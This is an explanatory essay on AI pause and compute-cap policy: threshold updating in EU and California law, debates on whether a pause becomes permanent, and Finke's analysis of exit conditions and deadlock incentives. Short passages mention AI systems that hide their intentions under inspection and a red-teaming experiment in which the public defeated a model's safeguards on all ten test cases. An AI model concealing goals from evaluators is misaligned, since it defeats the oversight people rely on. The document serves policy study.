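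The Commission can also change the threshold to reflect "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, and the power renews automatically unless either body objects. In Oh's bargaining model, a permanent cap erodes because one veto player can block an update. The EU procedure makes blocking harder because opponents need a majority against the change. When the duties took effect in August 2025, the Commission had not used the power, and the threshold was still 10²⁵.

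California gives its officials less authority. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency reset the threshold from 2027, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed in 2025, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. It requires the state's technology department to recommend changes to the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature must pass a new law to adopt them. If k is 10, developers could by that date use only 10²⁵ operations to match the capability of a 10²⁶ model from a year earlier, and the law would not cover the new model.

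Regulators also face pressure both to raise the threshold and to lower it. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, it would be 125 times bigger after three years. But if the threshold is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, it has to fall, by a factor of 27 over the same period if k is 3. Companies will mostly ask regulators to raise the threshold, because that exempts more of their models.

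A legislature could avoid repeated votes by writing the reduction into the law, but it would have to guess k. If the schedule assumed 3 and the true value was 10, then after three years a model trained at the reduced cap would match one that had originally needed 37 times the original cap. If the schedule assumed 10 and the true value was 2, the cap after three years would be 125 times lower than necessary. Officials could correct the schedule by testing the best models that developers can train at the cap, but they would learn of an error only after somebody had built a more capable model than the law intended.

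Inspectors can't enforce a cap that keeps falling either. The 16 H100s that the draft agreement would leave unmonitored need about two years to reach its cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. After three years, if k is 3 and the cap has fallen to match, the same chips could reach it in about 27 days. If k is 10, they would need less than 18 hours. Inspectors would have to monitor much smaller clusters, which are cheaper to buy and easier to hide.

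## How an AI pause could be ended or renewed by review

A government that has to keep revising a compute cap has regular opportunities to end it. People who worry about AI have long disagreed about whether a government would use those opportunities. In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted an online debate about pausing AI. *Pause For Thought*, an account of the debate in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, reports that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause meant and whether it would help.

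### Would a pause become permanent?

Matthew Barnett put the chance of a lasting halt at between 10 and 50 percent. He defined this as legal restrictions, with no fixed and predictable end date, that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. The estimate includes bans that are indefinite from the start, so it is not the chance that a six-month pause would become a lasting one. Barnett thought that could happen but did not call it very likely.

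He saw several ways to reach a lasting halt. Legislators could ban AI indefinitely out of the kind of fear that surrounds human cloning. They could also adopt a temporary halt and keep extending it. Or regulators could set standards that hardly anyone can meet, as with nuclear power in the United States, where building a reactor is legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990.

Barnett expected extension to be the default because he knew of no way to prove that a new AI system was safe. Many researchers worry most about a system that hides its intentions even under close inspection, and passing a test would prove little about such a system. He doubted that developers could supply proof of safety within decades if the law demanded it. Officials would also know that ending the halt could release an overhang, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities. A longer halt would make the expected jump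 larger, so each extension would strengthen the case for the next. People who feared for their jobs or just preferred the status quo might also support the halt.

Barnett's historical examples are weaker. Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and went on to close all its reactors. But it had already legislated a phase-out in 2002 and had postponed it only months before the accident, so the moratorium led back to an earlier policy. Barnett also counted the 1958 nuclear test moratorium as one that later became law, although it collapsed two years before the 1963 treaty. He also gave examples of short pauses, including scientists' 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms.

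Barnett's larger objection was to what governments would have to do to enforce a halt. He thought developers might eventually train a system as capable as a person with only 10²⁴ operations, based on one estimate of the brain's computing power. That much computing cost about $1 million in 2023, and as the price fell, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers as well as data centres. Any country that abandoned the halt could become extremely rich, so he thought only something close to a world government could enforce it for decades, and that this government would probably have to be a police state.

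Nora Belrose similarly argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that the world was unlikely ever to achieve an effective global pause, and that an effective one would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

### A short pause, late in development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats the length of a pause as a trade-off. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but meanwhile people keep dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. The simplest version of the model counts only people alive today, who have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a successful launch. If the chance that a launch kills everyone starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the best time to wait is

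*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 are the yearly death rates before and after launch. If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is about nine years if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and four years if it halves the risk each year. If research removes only 2 percent of the remaining risk each year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting would save too few lives to make up for the deaths in the meantime. A long pause therefore makes sense in this model only if the starting risk is high and safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress.

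These results depend heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom acknowledges that he showed in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile for someone who gives full weight to future generations. Many people alive today also care whether humanity outlives them, and the model leaves out this concern.

Bostrom wants the pause to come late because, in a more detailed version of the model, safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable of superhuman work. Researchers can then test that system instead of weaker ones, and use it to help them. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. Under the model, the best policy is often to move quickly towards that system and then wait a few months or years before releasing it fully.

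Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably tell when that point is near. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as what they train, and that requires more intrusive inspection. Scher and colleagues would therefore rather stop too early than risk stopping too late.

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause could go wrong. For instance, if a government pauses too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military. A brief moratorium could also become, in Bostrom's words, a "de facto permaban", or continue through extensions without anyone formally making it permanent.

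Procrastination could be one reason a pause is extended endlessly. Leaders could keep putting off the launch of a superintelligence, as a person who has resolved to swim may keep putting off getting into the cold water. Even leaders who do not procrastinate might wait indefinitely if those in power are always fairly young and healthy, because each new group would have its own reasons to delay.

The risk that a pause becomes permanent also depends on who imposes it. If the leading developer pauses to work on safety, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it grows out of a political movement that stigmatises the technology. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere else.

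### What supporters of a pause reply

Several people answered Barnett that a pause was more likely to collapse early than to last forever. If a halt required a global police state, most governments would rather abandon it. As developers in lax countries caught up, governments elsewhere would feel pressure to let their own resume. Bostrom partly agrees, writing that competition would probably prevent endless delay unless a single developer dominated or an international body had wide discretion over timing. The reply to Barnett is supported by the fact that rivals ended most of the past century's arms limits, although the American halt to nuclear testing has lasted since 1992.

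Scher and colleagues also worry more about collapse. They name countries outside the agreement and secret state projects in member countries as the main threats. They accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a hidden project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

Other supporters think a pause should last as long as the danger does. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants to stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until developers can guarantee their safety. In its view, training should never resume if nobody learns to make them safe. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* describes a pause of "indeterminate" length that would end only when there was a good enough consensus on how to develop safe systems of any power.

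Barnett and PauseAI could therefore both expect a pause to last thirty years but disagree about whether that would be a failure. PauseAI also wants strong democratic control over any safe superintelligence, so a technical breakthrough alone would not meet its conditions.

Supporters of an AI pause disagree about short pauses. In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), David Manheim argued that nobody can sensibly support or oppose a moratorium without knowing its details. Rob Bensinger replied in *Comments on Manheim’s “What’s in a Pause?”* that he would back almost any proposal that stopped progress towards AI smarter than humans. He wanted governments to enforce a global pause of several decades but would also welcome a brief voluntary one.

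In the discussion below that reply, Bensinger argued that if only three years remained, researchers had no realistic chance of solving the problem with or without a pause. He thought governments might as well have the extra time to act, even if a two-year pause added only six months in total. Manheim replied that researchers would find it harder to respond to each advance during 18 months of faster progress after a two-year pause than during three uninterrupted years of AI development. He would reject the pause if it reduced the chance of keeping control from 50 percent to 10 percent.

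Manheim also doubted that governments would react quickly when a pause ended. He expected them to want new evidence of danger before agreeing to a stronger limit, and a pause produces less of that evidence because AI advances more slowly. He preferred an indefinite moratorium under a global system of oversight. If governments would not agree to that at first, he thought a pause of several years with built-in reviews could still show whether safety was achievable, would take much longer or was impossible.

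### Tests for an exit condition

Finke gives the most detailed account of how the parties to an agreement might decide to end it. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap training compute, and that none of them can switch off another's chips. Governments would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which raise the cap, from termination conditions, which end the agreement for good. These differ in degree, because a high enough cap restrains nobody. Finke expects the cap to rise through a series of gradual increases.

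Earlier agreements offer little guidance on how to end a pause. Finke examined eight, including START, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found that none sets criteria for when it should end. They mostly regulate how a country may leave before the goal has been met. They may lack such criteria because most of them ban or restrict things that their members never wanted back, whereas most people who propose an AI pause expect to lift it.

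Finke judges a condition by asking four questions:

- Accuracy: would it be met only when the danger had really fallen, even if companies tried to meet it on paper and opponents of AI tried to prevent that?
- Verifiability: could every party see whether it had been met?
- Sovereignty: would it leave each government a plausible way out if its view of AI changed?
- Precedent: has something like it worked in an earlier agreement?

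Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That order is based on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic gains from AI. Governments that feared AI less would care more about keeping their freedom to leave.

The paper rates seven approaches:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
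|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the limit continues until all parties agree to end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit, with a vote on extension | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
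| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition that Finke rates high on accuracy. Nobody has yet turned it into a rule governments could apply. Governments might ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, but they might not accept its estimate, especially if they worried more about unemployment than extinction. A list of specific research problems would be easier to judge, although solving all of them might still leave AI dangerous.

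A test can also make an AI system look safer than it is. In one experiment that Finke describes, researchers paid people to try to make an AI system produce harmful output. Nobody succeeded on all ten test cases in about 3,000 hours of work. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had relied on the first result would have relaxed the limit too soon.

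A condition based on incidents has a different weakness, because someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident. One database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A few years with few incidents under a cap would also be weak evidence of what would happen without it. Finke still rates this condition high on verifiability. That seems generous, since Finke also accepts that people may dispute whether the AI system, its user or its maker caused the harm.

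A global project would let developers slow down without losing to competitors. But if the agreement could end only once a particular country had joined, that country could keep the limit in force by staying out.

Finke proposes leaving the preparedness condition to be written later, because nobody can yet write a good one. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

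Finke's plan borrows from the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members agreed to study the ozone layer before committing to cut emissions. The plan would instead restrict AI immediately and then use research to decide how the restrictions should end, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did.

### A disagreement in year five

Suppose the five years are almost over. The new organisation has proposed strict conditions, which one member supports and another rejects. A country outside the agreement has begun building a large data centre.

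Finke's agreement ends if the members fail to agree, which gives the advantage to the member that wants to resume. For example, the cautious member might value strict conditions at 10, weak conditions at 6 and expiry at 0, while the impatient member values the same outcomes at 2, 5 and 4. The impatient member would rather let the agreement expire than accept strict conditions, but both prefer weak conditions to expiry, so they can settle on those. If the foreign data centre raises the value of expiry to 6 for the impatient member, that member will reject weak conditions too, and the agreement will end even though nobody has shown that AI has become safe.

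Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the cap would instead remain if the members disagreed, because the draft has no end date and any member of its executive council can veto an amendment. A review conference would meet every three years, but the cautious member could still refuse any relaxation. The impatient member would have to accept the cap, violate it or leave the agreement. Companies that already owned models above the cap would keep their advantage.

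Under that draft, a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues want to prevent countries from joining, building up their chip industries and then leaving to use them. But a government alarmed by the foreign data centre would have to give up its chips to leave, just when it thought it needed them. Some governments would refuse to join on those terms, and others might leave and keep their chips.

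Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free to train larger models when the new centre opened. About 28 percent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

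Four months may still be too long if the cap is low. Finke's calculation assumes a cap roughly equal to the compute that one large data centre contributes to a frontier training run. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, an outside country could overtake the members without building a new data centre. A thousand H100 chips running at 40 percent of top speed would reach that cap in about a month.

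The foreign project could also unite the members if they were able to cut off its supply of chips, since they would then have a shared reason to extend the agreement while they did it. The outcome would therefore depend largely on whether export controls worked and whether the members trusted one another to enforce them.

Finke expects developers who are confident that the agreement will end to prepare for larger training runs before the vote. Manheim similarly expects companies to keep building data centres and collecting training data during a short pause. He thinks they would be more careful if a regulator might refuse permission afterwards, because their investment could be wasted.

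Suppose a company can build a data centre for $10 billion, and the centre will be worth $16 billion if the cap ends on schedule but only $4 billion if it continues. The company breaks even if the chance of expiry is 50 percent. It will build if it puts the chance at 80 percent, which gives the centre an expected value of $13.6 billion, but not at 30 percent, which gives it $7.6 billion. Once built, the centre is worth $12 billion more if the cap ends, so the company has a strong reason to lobby against renewal. Finke warns that a known expiry date lets every such company press its government at the same time.

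The parties could weaken this incentive by making renewal a real possibility, which would also give rival governments a reason to keep complying until the end. They could also limit preparation directly. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the executive council cap yearly AI chip production so that no country could stockpile chips before leaving. The cap would still allow enough chips to replace old ones and modestly expand approved uses.

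Finke's two-year extension would bring back the problem of a known end date. The plan provides for only one extension, so members that still disagreed in year seven would need a new agreement. If they did not expect to reach one, each would have a reason to start preparing for the pause to end as soon as the extension began.

### Other ways to end a limit

Much of the difference between exit designs comes from what happens when nobody agrees.

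| Design | If nobody agrees | Who gains from deadlock | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date with a vote on extension | The limit ends | Those who want to resume | Developers prepare for the end date |
| No end date until all parties agree | The limit stays | Those who want the halt, and owners of existing models above the cap | One member blocks every change |
| Ends when permanent rules arrive | The limit stays | Those who prefer the halt to any rules | They defeat the rules, or others pass empty ones |
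| Extension only on documented progress | The limit ends | Those who want to resume | They cut the research budget |
| Scheduled increases | The cap rises anyway | Those who want to resume | They block any vote to stop an increase |

A pause that ends when permanent rules are adopted is easy to check, but its supporters can prolong it by voting the rules down, as DeKalb County's commissioners showed. Adding a deadline only partly solves this. If the pause ends on the deadline even without rules, companies that want no rules can simply wait for that date. If it can end only after the deadline has passed and the rules have been adopted, people who want no AI can still block the rules indefinitely.

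A legislature could reduce both advantages by writing interim rules at the start, to take effect if it agreed on nothing else by the deadline. Neither side could then get its preferred outcome by delaying. The two sides would instead bargain over the interim rules, which might become permanent if both found them tolerable.

Requiring evidence of progress before each extension would stop officials from renewing a pause out of habit, but it is difficult to decide what counts as progress. The limit would lapse while the danger remained if researchers had made no progress, and it would not need extending if they had solved the problem. The requirement therefore makes most sense as a test of whether more time is likely to help.

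Bostrom's simplest model implies a minimum rate of progress for such a test. Another year of waiting is worthwhile only if *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) is greater than *m*₀ − *m*₁. Safety research has to remove a little over 2 percent of the remaining risk each year if that risk is 50 percent, more than 5 percent if it is 30 percent, and about 20 percent if it is 10 percent. The required rate rises as AI becomes safer because less danger remains to remove. Anyone who gives weight to future generations would set a lower rate.

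Nobody can measure the risk from advanced AI precisely enough to apply these numbers directly. Reviewers could instead check whether researchers had completed the work that the pause was supposed to make possible, such as new tests for hidden goals. They would also have to ask who controlled the research budget, since opponents of the pause could cut funding and later cite the lack of progress as a reason to end it.

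Scheduled increases would avoid a single large decision and limit the jump in compute at the end. A cap that rose from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP over five years would grow about fourfold each year. The largest training runs have recently grown about fivefold a year, so under this schedule developers would start at a lower level but could increase compute almost as fast. A cap that doubled each year would reach only 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after five years.

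A timetable would raise the limit whether or not AI had become safer. Reviewers could have the power to stop an increase, or each increase could need their approval. If they deadlocked, the increase would go ahead under the first rule, which favours developers, and be blocked under the second, which favours supporters of the limit. Either way, the deadlock would affect only one step, not the whole agreement. Less would be at stake in each annual vote than in Finke's single decision in year five, but members would have to bargain more often.

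None of these designs determines who may build data centres under a capacity limit or train models under a quota of approved runs. Auctioning the permits would give the public some of the gain that holders would get from free permits, but buyers of permanent permits would still fight to keep the limit.

Short leases would give permit holders less reason to defend the limit. Suppose a government auctions 100 one-year permits for $50 million each. The holders have paid only for the current year, so they lose little if the limit ends when their leases do. But the government would collect $5 billion a year and might come to depend on it, so a body that did not receive the money should decide whether to keep the limit. The government would also have to sell leases from the start, because holders of free permits would resist a later auction, as the airlines at LaGuardia did.
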